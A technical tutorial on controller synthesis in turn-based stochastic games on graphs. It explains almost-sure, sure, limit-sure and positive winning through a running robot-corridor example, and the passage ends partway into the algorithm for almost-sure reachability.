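# Reactive synthesis in stochastic games on graphs: almost-sure and probabilistic winning

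## Controller synthesis as a game with chance

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a specification. The controller is part of a reactive system, such as a lift, a communication protocol or a mobile robot, which continually exchanges signals with its surroundings and never delivers a final answer. The specification defines which infinite behaviours are acceptable. An algorithm then either returns a controller that keeps the system within them, whatever the surroundings do, or proves that no such controller exists. When part of the surroundings behaves randomly, the usual model is a game on a finite graph between a controller, an adversarial environment and chance.

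The logician Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem in 1957 for circuits that turn an endless stream of inputs into an endless stream of outputs. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* recounts that Büchi and Landweber solved it in 1969 by treating it as a game in which one player chooses the inputs, the other chooses the outputs, and a winning strategy for the output player is a correct circuit. Their specification language made the computation impractical. Pnueli and Rosner's *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (1989) returned to the problem with temporal logic, a language for describing behaviour over time that requires less computation. Earlier attempts with temporal logic had checked only whether some behaviour satisfies the formula, which is too weak a test. Pnueli's later talk *Synthesis of Designs* (2006) credits Rosner with requiring the specification to hold against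 every possible environment, including hostile ones. It also gives an example of a specification that many behaviours satisfy but no controller can implement, because the output has to match an input that has not arrived yet.

These games treat everything the controller can't choose as an adversary's move, which is too pessimistic for random events. Doyen and Guha (2026), in *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games*, give the example of a network that loses each message with a fixed probability p. A sender that keeps resending fails k times in a row with probability p^k, which approaches 0 as k grows. If an adversary controlled the losses, it could drop every copy and no sender would ever succeed. Synthesis can model random events with a third kind of vertex, where a fixed probability distribution determines the next move. The mathematics for this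 already existed. Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games with simultaneous moves in 1953, and Anne Condon studied the turn-based version in 1992. Chatterjee and Piterman (2018), in *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games*, cite Condon for the turn-based model that synthesis now uses.

### The graph and its three kinds of vertex

A turn-based stochastic game is played on a finite directed graph whose vertices are divided among the controller, the environment and chance. Each chance vertex v has a probability distribution δ(v) over its successors. A token starts on some vertex and moves along one edge at each step. The controller and the environment choose the edge at their own vertices, and at a chance vertex v the successor is drawn from δ(v). Every vertex has at least one outgoing edge, so the token can always move. Both players see the whole graph and every move.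 The infinite path the token traces is called a play, and a finite initial piece of it is called a history.

We use one small example throughout, with invented numbers. A robot must reach the far end of a corridor, and it can either go directly across a slippery floor or take a detour that it shares with another vehicle.

| Vertex | Owner | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | controller | direct, to c1; detour, to e |
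| c1 | chance | to goal with probability 0.9; to crash with probability 0.1 |
| e | environment | yields, to goal; blocks, to c2 |
| c2 | chance | to goal with probability 1/2; back to s0 with probability 1/2 |
| goal | absorbing | to itself only |
| crash | absorbing | to itself only |

The modeller must decide whether an uncertain event belongs to the environment or to chance, and the choice matters. If a month of observation showed that the other vehicle blocks three times in ten, independently of everything else, e could be a chance vertex with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Without such figures, an environment vertex is the cautious choice. It needs no probabilities and covers every pattern of blocking, including patterns that depend on what the robot has done so far. However, the analysis is then pessimistic because it assumes the worst pattern.

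Without chance vertices, the graph is an ordinary two-player game, the kind that Büchi and Landweber used. With chance vertices and only one player, it is a Markov decision process, the standard model for planning under uncertainty. With chance vertices alone, it is a Markov chain. Much of the literature, including Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023) in *Games on Graphs*, counts chance as half a player, so a "2½-player game" is the full model and a "1½-player game" is a Markov decision process. Papers on Markov decision processes also tend to let the player choose an action, which then fixes a distribution over the next vertex. This differs only in notation, since placing a chance vertex after each action turns one form into the other.

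### Strategies, and the probability of a play

A strategy for the controller assigns a next edge to every history that ends in a controller vertex. The environment's strategies have the same form. A pure strategy selects one edge, while a randomised strategy gives a probability distribution over the edges. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current vertex. Finite-memory strategies lie between memoryless strategies and those that depend on the entire history. They use a machine with finitely many states that updates its state at every move, and the choice of edge depends on the current vertex and the machine's state. This class is important for synthesis because, as Chatterjee and Piterman point out, finite-memory strategies are the ones that a finite-state device can carry out.

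In the corridor, the strategy "always detour" is pure and memoryless. "Detour on the first visit to s0 and go direct on any later visit" is pure and needs one bit of memory. "Toss a fair coin at every visit to s0" is memoryless and randomised.

Once both players have fixed their strategies, σ for the controller and τ for the environment, and a start vertex is given, only random events remain, and every history has a definite probability. It is the product of one factor per step: the probability under δ at a chance vertex, under σ at a controller vertex and under τ at an environment vertex. A pure strategy contributes factors of 1 and 0. Take the one-bit strategy above, against a vehicle that always blocks:

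- s0, e, c2, goal has probability 1/2;
- s0, e, c2, s0, c1, goal has probability 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.45;
- s0, e, c2, s0, c1, crash has probability 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.05.

The robot therefore arrives with probability 0.95. Under the coin-tossing strategy, the same vehicle produces a loop, and the probability x of arriving from s0 satisfies x = 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × (1/2 + x/2), so x = 14/15, or about 0.933.

Plays are infinite, and a single play usually has probability 0. For example, against the blocking vehicle, "always detour" allows the play that circles through s0, e and c2 forever. The probability of still circling after k rounds is (1/2)^k, which tends to 0, so this play has probability 0. Probabilities are therefore defined on sets of plays, starting with cylinders. The cylinder of a history contains all plays that begin with that history, and has the same probability as the history. Carathéodory's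 extension theorem, which *Games on Graphs* and *On Strong Determinacy of Countable Stochastic Games* (2017) both apply, uniquely extends these probabilities to all sets that can be built from cylinders by countable unions, countable intersections and complements. Every objective in this subject is such a set. The objective "the robot reaches the goal" is the union of the cylinders of all histories that end with the first arrival at goal.

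The controller does not know τ in advance, so the relevant value for σ is its lowest probability of success over all τ. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) defines σ as winning for a threshold λ if this value is at least λ. The one-bit strategy guarantees 0.95 because yielding only helps the robot, and after one block the robot avoids the vehicle. Going direct at once guarantees 0.9. Other definitions of winning require success on every play, with probability 1, or with some positive probability, and they differ on cases like the circling play above.

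Fixing only one player's strategy is also useful. If the vehicle always blocks, the edge from e to goal is never used, and the robot faces a Markov decision process with a single choice to make. Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, states more generally that when all the other players follow fixed memoryless strategies, the remaining player's problem is a Markov decision process. To check a proposed memoryless strategy for the controller, one can likewise fix it in the graph and solve the Markov decision process that the environment then faces.

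### What the controller has to achieve

The controller's objective is the set of plays that it wins, and the environment's objective is the complement of that set. Most of the theory concerns four kinds of objective.

A **reachability** objective requires at least one visit to a target set. For example, a delivery robot must bring its parcel to room 12, and what it does afterwards does not matter.

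A **safety** objective requires that the play never enter a bad set. For example, the robot must never roll into the stairwell. Safety is the complement of reachability, so when the controller pursues one, the environment pursues the other. In the corridor, the circling play satisfies "never reach crash" but not "reach goal".

A **Büchi** objective, named after the logician J. Richard Büchi, requires infinitely many visits to a target set. For example, a patrol robot may have to keep returning to its charging dock forever, with no limit on the time between visits.

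A **parity** objective assigns each vertex a whole number, called a priority, and the controller wins a play if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Such objectives handle ordinary conditional requirements well. Suppose that a lift must keep coming to the fifth floor if people there keep calling it, and that its alarm may go off only finitely many times. Each vertex gets the first priority that applies: 3 if the alarm sounds, 2 if the lift opens its doors on the fifth floor, 1 if there is a call from that floor, and 0 otherwise. If the alarm sounds infinitely often, the highest recurring priority is 3 and the controller loses. If the alarm stops and the lift keeps serving the floor, it is 2 and the controller wins. If the alarm and the service both stop but the calls continue, it is 1 and the controller loses. If the calls stop too, it is 0 and the controller wins, because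 nobody is waiting.

Büchi, reachability and safety objectives can all be expressed as parity objectives. For Büchi, the target gets priority 2 and everything else gets priority 1. Reachability uses the same priorities but makes the target absorbing. For safety, the bad set is made absorbing with priority 1, and everything else gets priority 2. Raising every priority by one turns a parity objective into its complement, so both players have parity objectives. Only recurring priorities count, so finitely many moves at the start of a play never change its outcome. Chatterjee and Piterman, among others, let the lowest recurring priority decide, and *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) uses the same convention. Replacing each priority p by 2d − p, where d is the largest priority in use, converts one convention into the other, because it reverses the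 order and keeps even numbers even.

### From a temporal-logic formula to a parity game

Few engineers would want to write priorities by hand, so they write formulas instead, most often in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced for reasoning about programs. An LTL formula describes one infinite sequence of observations. It combines basic statements such as "a request is present" using *and*, *or*, *not* and the temporal operators *next* and *until*. The operators *eventually* and *always* can be defined from these. "Always (request implies eventually grant)" is a typical requirement.

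An automaton tracks the status of the formula during the play. Finkbeiner works this out for the request formula, where two states are enough. State p means that no request is waiting, and q means that one is. A request without a simultaneous grant leads from p to q, and a grant leads from q back to p. The formula holds exactly if the play visits p infinitely often, so p gets priority 2 and q priority 1. The automaton becomes a game when each step is split into two moves, with the controller first choosing whether to grant and the environment then choosing whether to request. The game has six positions, p and q for the controller and four intermediate ones for the environment. A controller that always grants keeps the automaton in p and wins. The specification does not forbid grants that nobody requested, and a synthesis algorithm can exploit such gaps.

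Longer formulas need a systematic translation. The standard first step produces a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, whose states are, roughly, sets of subformulas that the rest of the sequence still has to satisfy. Such an automaton may have several possible runs on the same sequence, and it accepts if at least one of them visits accepting states infinitely often. This is not enough for a game, because somebody would have to choose the run during the play, without knowing the future. For example, a nondeterministic automaton handles the requirement "from some point on, the motor stays off" by jumping, at the right moment, into a state that allows no further motor activity. If the controller chooses this moment and the environment then switches the motor on one last time, the controller loses even though the play satisfies the formula. A random event could have the same effect.

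The second step therefore makes the automaton deterministic, so that it has exactly one run on each sequence. For the motor, one state with two transitions is enough. The transition taken when the motor is on has priority 1, and the one taken when it is off has priority 0. No deterministic Büchi automaton can express this requirement, so the construction uses deterministic parity automata, which can express every LTL formula.

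The last step forms the product of the system graph and the automaton. Its vertices are pairs (v, q) of a graph vertex and an automaton state. Each edge from v to v′ becomes an edge from (v, q) to (v′, q′), where q′ is the state that the automaton enters from q on reading the label of v′. The pair (v, q) has the same owner as v and the same priority as q, and edges out of chance vertices keep their probabilities. Because the automaton is deterministic, each play of the original graph corresponds to exactly one play of the product, and corresponding events have the same probability. A memoryless strategy on the product becomes a finite-memory strategy on the original graph, with the automaton as the memory.

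In the corridor example, let the specification be "eventually goal, and always (c2 implies next always not c2)", which means that the robot must arrive and the vehicle may block it at most once. A deterministic automaton for this has five states. Four record whether c2 and goal have each occurred, and the fifth is a dead end after a second visit to c2. Of the 6 × 5 = 30 possible pairs of vertex and automaton state, 17 are reachable from the start. The vertex s0 has separate copies for "not yet blocked" and "blocked once", so the controller can detour in the first and go direct in the second. This is the one-bit strategy again, and it guarantees a winning probability of 0.95. No memoryless strategy on the original graph can match it. Always going direct gives 0.9, always detouring gives 1/2 against a vehicle that always blocks, and the best random mixture of the two stays near 0.901.

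### The price of the translation

Each of the two automaton constructions can increase the size exponentially. A formula of length n leads to a Büchi automaton with up to 2^O(n) states, where O(n) stands for some constant multiple of n. Shmuel Safra's construction turns a Büchi automaton with m states into a deterministic one with up to 2^O(m log m) states, and Nir Piterman later adapted it to produce parity automata directly. Together, the two steps give a doubly exponential bound of 2^(2^O(n)) states. With the hidden constants set to 1 and the logarithm left out, a formula of length 10 would lead to 1,024 states after the first step and 2^1024 states, a number with 309 digits, after the second.

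According to *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008), both exponential steps are unavoidable in the worst case, and deciding whether an LTL formula has a controller is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) sketches why this lower bound holds. For any alternating Turing machine (an abstract computer whose steps resemble the moves of two opponents) that uses exponential memory, one can write an LTL specification that has a controller exactly if the machine accepts its input. Games without chance are a special case of games with chance, so the lower bound applies to both.

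Typical formulas need far smaller automata than the worst case, as the two-state automaton for requests and grants suggests, and tools take advantage of that. The solver ltlsynt translates a formula into a deterministic automaton and then into a parity game, as described above. *The 4th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2017)* (2017) describes how ltlsynt keeps the automata small by putting priorities on transitions instead of states. *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) gave a translation that avoids Safra's construction and still meets the optimal bound. On synthesis specifications, it produced substantially smaller automata than Spot, the library on which ltlsynt builds. According to *From Muller to Parity and Rabin Automata* (2023), translating LTL into deterministic parity automata remained the limiting factor in LTL synthesis,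 since good algorithms for parity games without chance already existed.

After the translation, the size of the game graph becomes the measure of cost, and three terms from complexity theory suffice for most of the results:

- A problem is solvable in polynomial time if some algorithm needs at most a fixed power of the input size in steps.
- It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
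- It is in coNP if every "no" answer has such a certificate.

Deciding whether the controller can win a stochastic parity game with at least a given probability is in both NP and coNP. Chatterjee and Piterman recall that each player has a pure memoryless optimal strategy. Such a strategy consists of one edge per vertex, so it is short enough to serve as a certificate, and checking it only requires solving a Markov decision process.

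## Sure, almost-sure, limit-sure and positive-probability winning

In a game with chance, one pair of strategies usually leads to many plays, and the objective may hold on some and fail on others. "The controller wins" can therefore mean several things. *Concurrent Reachability Games* distinguishes three senses in which a player can reach a target: surely, almost surely and limit-surely. Synthesis also needs a weaker notion, winning with positive probability, and a number called the value.

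Let Φ be the objective. A controller strategy σ and an environment strategy τ *allow* a play if every move in the play has positive probability under them. Pr(σ, τ) is the probability that Φ holds when the players follow σ and τ from a given start vertex.

| Notion | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Sure winning | ∃σ ∀τ: σ and τ allow only plays in Φ | The strategy succeeds however chance falls |
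| Almost-sure winning | ∃σ ∀τ: Pr(σ, τ) = 1 | Failing plays may exist, but their total probability is 0 |
| Limit-sure winning | ∀ε > 0 ∃σ ∀τ: Pr(σ, τ) ≥ 1 − ε | The controller can get as close to probability 1 as it likes |
| Positive winning | ∃σ ∀τ: Pr(σ, τ) > 0 | The environment can't rule out success |
| Value | sup over σ of inf over τ of Pr(σ, τ) | The best probability that the controller can guarantee, or approach |

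In the four definitions of winning, σ comes before τ, so a winning strategy has to work even against an environment that knows it. For limit-sure winning, ε comes before σ, so the controller may use a different strategy for each ε, and no single strategy has to win with probability 1. The controller wins limit-surely if and only if the value is 1.

Each of the four kinds of winning implies the next. *Concurrent Omega-Regular Games* (de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2000) includes two more kinds in this chain. Bounded winning, which lies between limit-sure and positive winning, requires the probability of success to be at least some fixed positive number, whatever the environment does. Existential winning, the weakest kind, requires only that the two strategies always allow at least one play in Φ. In turn-based games without chance, sure, almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide.

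### The corridor under each definition

In the corridor example, let the objective be to reach goal. The strategy "always detour" wins almost surely from s0, because the play that circles through s0, e and c2 forever has probability 0 even if the vehicle blocks every time.

However, the robot can't win surely from s0, because every strategy allows a failing play. A strategy either always detours, which allows the circling play, or at some point goes direct against a vehicle that has blocked so far, which allows a crash.

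From c1, nobody has a choice left, and the robot wins positively, with value 0.9, but not almost surely.

The result is different if the objective is only to avoid crash. "Always detour" then wins surely, because circling forever is not a failure. *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (2011) notes that almost-sure and sure winning coincide for safety objectives in general. A play violates a safety objective after finitely many moves, and every finite history that the strategies allow has positive probability, so if any allowed play fails, the probability of failure is above 0. A play can also fail a reachability objective by continuing forever without reaching the target, and the probabilities of its infinitely many moves can multiply to 0.

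If we add an edge from e to itself, the vehicle can stay at e forever and so prevent a robot that has taken the detour from reaching goal. The robot can still go direct and succeed with probability 0.9. It can't guarantee more, because going direct is the only way to reach goal if the vehicle never leaves e. The robot therefore no longer wins almost surely from s0, and the value there falls from 1 to 0.9.

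| Vertex | Original corridor | Value | With waiting at e | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | almost sure | 1 | positive | 0.9 |
| c1 | positive | 0.9 | positive | 0.9 |
| e | almost sure | 1 | none | 0 |
| c2 | almost sure | 1 | positive | 0.95 |
| goal | sure | 1 | sure | 1 |
| crash | none | 0 | none | 0 |

The table lists the strongest kind of winning at each vertex. It leaves out limit-sure winning because that is always the same as almost-sure winning in these games. The value at c2 is 0.95 because the play moves from there to goal or back to s0 with probability 1/2 each, and the value at s0 is 0.9.

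An edge that permits waiting forever may be more pessimistic than the modeller intended. If the wait ended with probability even as low as 1/1000 at each step, a chance vertex could represent it, and taking the detour would again win almost surely.

### Determinacy

Suppose that the controller can't win almost surely from some vertex. Taken literally, this says only that for every σ there is some τ with Pr(σ, τ) < 1. The environment might need a different answer to each controller strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, where every fixed choice loses to some other choice but none beats them all. In a finite turn-based game with a parity objective, a single environment strategy is enough. According to *Banach-Mazur Parity Games and Almost-sure Winning Strategies* (2018), one of two things holds at every vertex:

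- the controller has a memoryless strategy that satisfies the objective with probability 1 against every environment strategy;
- the environment has a memoryless strategy that violates the objective with positive probability against every controller strategy.

In the corridor with waiting, "always wait at e" is such an environment strategy. A robot that takes the detour never arrives, and one that takes the direct route crashes with probability 0.1. The vehicle's strategy doesn't depend on which route the robot will take.

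*Stochastic Window Mean-Payoff Games* (2023) states the same fact in terms of regions: one player wins with positive probability from exactly those vertices where the other does not win almost surely. This divides the vertices into three sets. In the corridor with waiting, the controller wins almost surely from goal, and the environment wins almost surely from e and crash. From s0, c1 and c2, both players win with positive probability, since each can keep the other's probability of success below 1. The value is strictly between 0 and 1 at exactly these three vertices.

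Sure winning has a counterpart too. By de Alfaro and Henzinger's duality theorem, if the controller can't win surely, the environment has a strategy that allows at least one violating play, whatever the controller does. In the original corridor, the vehicle that always blocks has such a strategy. The violating play may have probability 0, so this is much weaker than violating the objective with positive probability.

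Determinacy of the value means that the supremum over σ of the infimum over τ equals the infimum over τ of the supremum over σ, so the order in which the players choose their strategies does not matter. *Stochastic Games with Synchronizing Objectives* (2022) credits this result to Donald Martin, whose theorem covers all Borel objectives, the sets built from cylinders as in the previous section. The theorem does not guarantee that some strategy attains the value, since an infinite sequence of ever better strategies might approach it without any strategy reaching it. Ruling this out for parity objectives requires examining the strategies themselves.

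### Why optimal strategies need neither memory nor randomisation

A strategy is optimal if it guarantees the value. In finite turn-based games with a parity objective, both players have optimal strategies that are pure and memoryless. Condon proved this for reachability. *Quantitative stochastic parity games* (Chatterjee, Jurdziński and Henzinger, 2004) extended it to parity objectives, using a difficult theorem about games with simultaneous moves. Zielonka's *Perfect-information Stochastic Parity Games* gave an elementary proof by induction on the number of edges the controller can choose among.

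The induction starts with games in which the controller has one outgoing edge at each of its vertices. Only the environment has choices, so the game is a Markov decision process. Its long-run behaviour depends on end components. An end component is a strongly connected part of the graph that contains every edge out of its chance vertices and at least one edge out of each of its other vertices. The environment can keep the play inside an end component forever. With probability 1, the vertices and edges that a play uses infinitely often form an end component.

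The environment wins if the highest priority that recurs infinitely often is odd. Its best strategy first maximizes the probability of reaching an end component whose highest priority is odd. Once inside one, it always moves one step closer to a vertex with that priority. Random moves may take the play off the shortest path, but the strategy gets infinitely many attempts, so the play visits such vertices infinitely often with probability 1. Both stages depend only on the current vertex.

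For the induction step, take a controller vertex s with two outgoing edges, a and b. Let A be the game without b, and B the game without a. Both are smaller, so both have values and the controller has a pure memoryless optimal strategy in each. Suppose the value at s is at least as high in A as in B. Zielonka shows that the same then holds at every other vertex, and that the controller's optimal strategy for A remains optimal in the full game.

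The controller could do better only by switching between a and b. To show that switching doesn't help, the proof constructs an environment strategy that splits the history into stretches at each visit to s. When the controller leaves s through a, the environment continues its optimal strategy for A as if only the earlier stretches that began with a had happened. When the controller leaves through b, the environment does the same with B and the stretches that began with b.

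If a play takes both edges infinitely often and never reaches a vertex where the controller could win almost surely, then with probability 1 the highest recurring priority is odd in the a-stretches and also in the b-stretches. The larger of two odd numbers is odd, so the environment also wins the combined play. A separate calculation shows that plays reaching such a vertex have total probability at most the value at s in game A.

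This environment strategy uses memory, but the environment also has a pure memoryless optimal strategy, which follows from swapping the two players' roles throughout the argument.

The key step is that interleaving two losing plays produces another losing play. Objectives without this property may require memory. Suppose a patrol robot must visit both a left and a right dock infinitely often and chooses between them at a junction. Always turning the same way loses, but alternating wins. A pure memoryless strategy cannot alternate because it makes the same choice every time the robot reaches the junction.

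In the corridor, the controller has a choice only at s0, so it has two pure memoryless strategies. "Always detour" guarantees reaching goal with probability 1, and "always direct" guarantees it with probability 0.9. The one-bit and coin-tossing strategies from the previous section fall between the two. The one-bit strategy was optimal in that section only because the specification allowed at most one block.

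Limit-sure and almost-sure winning therefore coincide. If the controller wins limit-surely from a vertex, the value there is 1. A finite graph has only finitely many pure memoryless strategies, and one of them is optimal, so it achieves probability 1 against every environment strategy, which is almost-sure winning. The argument fails when the players move simultaneously. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) discusses the hide-or-run game, in which one player can get home with any probability below 1, but not with probability 1.

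The graph must also be finite. Zielonka mentions infinite graphs on which a single player with a Büchi objective needs memory even to come close to the value.

### Which answers depend on the exact probabilities

If the probability 1/2 at c2 is replaced by any p strictly between 0 and 1, the robot still wins almost surely, but not surely, from s0. If p = 1, the edge back to s0 disappears and the robot wins surely by taking the detour. If p = 0, a vehicle that always blocks can keep the robot circling, and the value at s0 drops to 0.9.

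In finite turn-based stochastic games with parity objectives, whether the controller can win almost surely or with positive probability depends on which edges have positive probability, but not on how large the probabilities are. Fixing memoryless strategies for both players turns the game into a finite Markov chain. With probability 1, the play enters a bottom strongly connected component, a set of vertices that can all reach one another and that no edge leaves, and then visits every vertex in it infinitely often. The controller therefore wins with probability 1 exactly when the highest priority is even in every bottom component that the play can reach. This condition depends only on which edges have positive probability. The result extends from Markov chains to games because these games are determined with memoryless strategies, and applying the same argument to the opponent covers positive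 winning.

Hart, Sharir and Pnueli (1983) proved an early result of this kind for programs in *Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs*. They studied concurrent processes that may toss coins, while a scheduler decides which process moves next. They gave conditions under which the processes reach a set of goal states with probability 1 under every fair schedule. For finite state spaces, the conditions depend only on which transitions are possible.

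In infinite systems, unlike finite ones, whether a target is reached with probability 1 can depend on the exact transition probabilities, not only on which moves are possible. Consider a walk on the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on that moves up by one with probability q and down by one otherwise. From 1, it reaches 0 with probability 1 if q is at most 1/2, but with probability (1 − q)/q if q is larger.

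This independence is one of the main attractions of qualitative analysis for engineers. A designer who knows that a radio link sometimes loses messages and sometimes delivers them can prove almost-sure delivery without knowing the loss rate. But the result then depends entirely on which probabilities are zero and which are positive. *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) shows this with two vertices and the objective of visiting the second infinitely often. The first vertex has value 0 if it leads only to itself, but value 1 if it also leads to the second with any positive probability, however small.

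Values strictly between 0 and 1 depend on the transition probabilities. If the floor became more slippery and c1 led to goal with probability 0.6, c1 would still be positively winning, but its value would be 0.6.

### How slow and how unlikely success can be

Almost-sure winning puts no limit on the time until success. Suppose c2 leads to goal with probability 1/1000 and otherwise back to s0. "Always detour" still wins almost surely, but against a vehicle that always blocks, the robot needs 1,000 passes on average. It has a one-half chance of having arrived after 693 passes and a 99% chance after 4,603. A robot that gave up after ten detours and then went direct would arrive with probability 0.901, in at most 32 moves. This quicker strategy is worse by the qualitative definitions because it does not win almost surely.

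In a finite reachability game, a memoryless strategy that wins almost surely reaches the target in finite expected time. This follows from an estimate in *Simple Stochastic Games* (Zielonka, 2018). Let n be the number of vertices and β the smallest positive transition probability. From every vertex the play can visit under this strategy, it reaches the target within n moves with probability at least β^n, whatever the environment does. The probability of not having reached the target after m rounds of n moves each is therefore at most (1 − β^n)^m. Summing this over all m and multiplying by n bounds the expected number of moves by n/β^n.

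The true number can also be exponential. Suppose the play must get 40 heads in a row from a fair coin and starts again after every tail. It succeeds almost surely, but takes 2^41 − 2 (about 2.2 trillion) tosses on average, or about 70,000 years at one toss per second.

In infinite systems, the expected time to reach a target can be infinite even when the target is reached with probability 1. For example, a walk on the integers that moves left or right with equal probability returns to its starting point with probability 1, but its expected return time is infinite. *Termination Analysis of Probabilistic Programs with Martingales*, by Chatterjee, Fu and Novotný, therefore treats termination with probability 1 and bounded expected running time as separate questions.

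Positive winning can also be of little practical use. If any tail in the 40 tosses leads to crash instead of a new start, the start vertex is still positively winning, but its value is 2^−40, less than one in a trillion. In general, the value at a positively winning vertex of a finite reachability game is at least β^n, and a chain of k chance vertices that each continue with probability β has value β^k.

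If the controller wins with positive probability from every vertex of a finite reachability game, it wins almost surely from every vertex, because each failed attempt leaves it at a vertex from which it can still win with probability at least β^n. *Stochastic Window Mean-Payoff Games* uses a similar fact to compute almost-sure winning regions for other objectives. In the corridor, c1 is not almost-sure winning only because the robot cannot leave crash. If a slip led back to s0 instead, the robot would win almost surely from every vertex, even if it always went direct.

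### Choosing a requirement for a safety-critical system

Chatterjee and Piterman reserve sure winning for a critical condition that "cannot be compromised at any cost". It suits hazards that the controller can always avoid by its own choices, such as driving into a stairwell when another route exists. The usual objection to sure winning is that it treats chance as an adversary, as in the lossy network example. This objection is strong for reachability and repeated visits but does not apply to safety, where almost-sure winning is exactly as hard to achieve.

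For safety, the more serious problem is that both notions may be unachievable. Suppose that a robot's brakes fail with probability one in a billion at every step, and that such a failure causes a crash. Over an infinite play, the robot crashes with probability 1 under every controller, so the value of "never crash" is 0. At one step per second, the risk over a year is about 3%, which a designer might want to compare with the risk of other designs. The specification then has to set a mission length, for example by adding a step counter to the vertices, and require a high enough probability of surviving until the end.

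Almost-sure winning fits progress requirements that the system can attempt repeatedly, such as delivering a message or finding a free charging dock. It assumes that each attempt has a fresh chance of success. If the robot fails at c2 because a fallen shelf blocks the way, every later attempt fails too, and a model with independent attempts overstates the chance of success. Almost-sure winning can also be too strict, since a vertex with value 1 − 10^−10 fails the test just as a vertex with value 0.01 does.

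The missing time limit matters most when requests keep coming. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (*Stochastic Games with Finitary Objectives*, 2009) object that a system can answer every request while the delays grow without limit. In their example, the environment delays the play for k steps in round k, and the play still satisfies the parity objective. They propose finitary objectives, which require some bound on the delays in each play but do not fix it in advance.

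This excludes their example, but it also excludes many ordinary systems. Suppose the corridor robot returns to s0 after each delivery and the vehicle always blocks. With c2 at its original probability of 1/2, the robot makes infinitely many deliveries with probability 1. But for any number b, it also fails b passes in a row infinitely often with probability 1, so the delays are unbounded. A probability for each deadline is more informative here. For example, a given delivery takes more than 20 passes with probability 2^−20, which is less than one in a million.

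Specifications for finite turn-based games don't need to treat limit-sure winning separately, because it coincides with almost-sure winning. Positive winning is too weak a requirement for a controller, but it is useful for diagnosis. Abdulla, Clemente and colleagues show in *Stochastic Parity Games on Lossy Channel Systems* that if the controller can't reach its target with positive probability from a vertex, the environment has a memoryless strategy that avoids the target on every play. No controller can fix this, so the system or the assumptions about its surroundings need to change. Security analysts can also use positive winning to look for attacks that succeed with positive probability.

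When failure is unavoidable, the natural requirement is a threshold on the value, such as arriving with probability at least 0.99. This requires numerical probabilities, and errors in them affect the result. A threshold also treats all failures alike. In the corridor with waiting, the optimal strategy for reaching the goal takes the direct route, which arrives with probability 0.9 and otherwise crashes. Most operators would rather have the robot always detour, because it then never crashes, although its guaranteed probability of arrival is 0 since the vehicle may wait forever.

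The objective has to express this preference, for example by requiring "never crash" surely and "reach goal" only almost surely, the kind of combination that Doyen and Guha study. In the original corridor, "always detour" meets both requirements. In the version with waiting at e, no strategy meets both, so the designer must choose which one to relax.

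## Computing the winning states for reachability, safety and repeated visits

The winning states of the six-vertex corridor are easy to find by eye, but the product of a system graph and an automaton can have millions of vertices. For reachability, safety and Büchi objectives, short algorithms find the winning states by following edges backwards from a target. They use the edges and the owner of each vertex but not the probabilities, because qualitative winning doesn't depend on how large the probabilities are. Below, n is the number of vertices, m the number of edges and β the smallest positive transition probability.

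### Reaching a target with positive probability

Let T be the target set. The controller's positive attractor to T is the set of vertices that the following procedure collects. It starts with the layer A₀ = T. Each new layer Aᵢ₊₁ contains Aᵢ and every vertex v that meets the condition for its owner:

- v belongs to the controller, and at least one successor of v is in Aᵢ;
- v belongs to the environment, and all successors of v are in Aᵢ;
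- v belongs to chance, and at least one successor of v is in Aᵢ.

The procedure stops when a layer adds no new vertices, which happens after at most n steps. The result A is the least fixed point of the rule, the smallest set that contains T and to which the rule adds no vertex.

In the corridor with T = {goal}, the first step adds the chance vertices c1 and c2. The second step adds s0, which has an edge to c1, and e, whose successors goal and c2 are now both in the set. No step adds the vertex crash.

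A is exactly the set of vertices from which the controller can reach T with positive probability. To see that the controller can do this from A, let the rank of a vertex be the index of the first layer that contains it. At its own vertices, the controller moves to a successor of lower rank. At environment vertices, every successor has lower rank. At chance vertices, the play moves to a successor of lower rank with probability at least β. Ranks are below n, so the play reaches T within n moves with probability at least β^n.

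Outside A, no controller vertex or chance vertex has a successor in A, since any such vertex would itself have been added to A. Every environment vertex outside A has at least one successor outside A. If the environment always picks such a successor, every play that starts outside A avoids T, so the controller's probability of success is 0. Doyen and Guha call the complement of A a trap for the controller, because no controller or chance move leaves it and the environment can always stay inside.

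Computing A takes time O(m). The algorithm keeps a count of each environment vertex's successors still outside A. When a vertex joins A, the algorithm goes through its incoming edges once, lowers the counts and adds any vertex that now qualifies.

The sure attractor treats chance as an opponent, so a chance vertex joins only if all its successors are already in the set. The same proof, with chance on the environment's side, shows that this is the sure winning set for reachability. In the corridor, the sure attractor to goal contains only goal, because c1 can join only after crash, c2 only after s0, s0 only after c1 or e, and e only after c2.

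The environment can surely avoid goal only from crash. From the other four vertices, neither player wins surely. Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger point out in *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games* that this can happen in turn-based games with chance, even for reachability. Without chance vertices, the two attractors are the same set, and from every vertex one of the players wins surely.

### The loop for almost-sure reachability

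The robot wins almost surely from four vertices of the corridor, but the positive attractor to goal contains five and the sure attractor only one. The positive attractor is too large because it includes c1, where one bad draw ends the play at crash. The algorithm therefore finds the vertices from which the robot cannot guarantee a positive probability of reaching T, removes them and every vertex from which the environment or chance could lead the play to them, and repeats on the remaining vertices.

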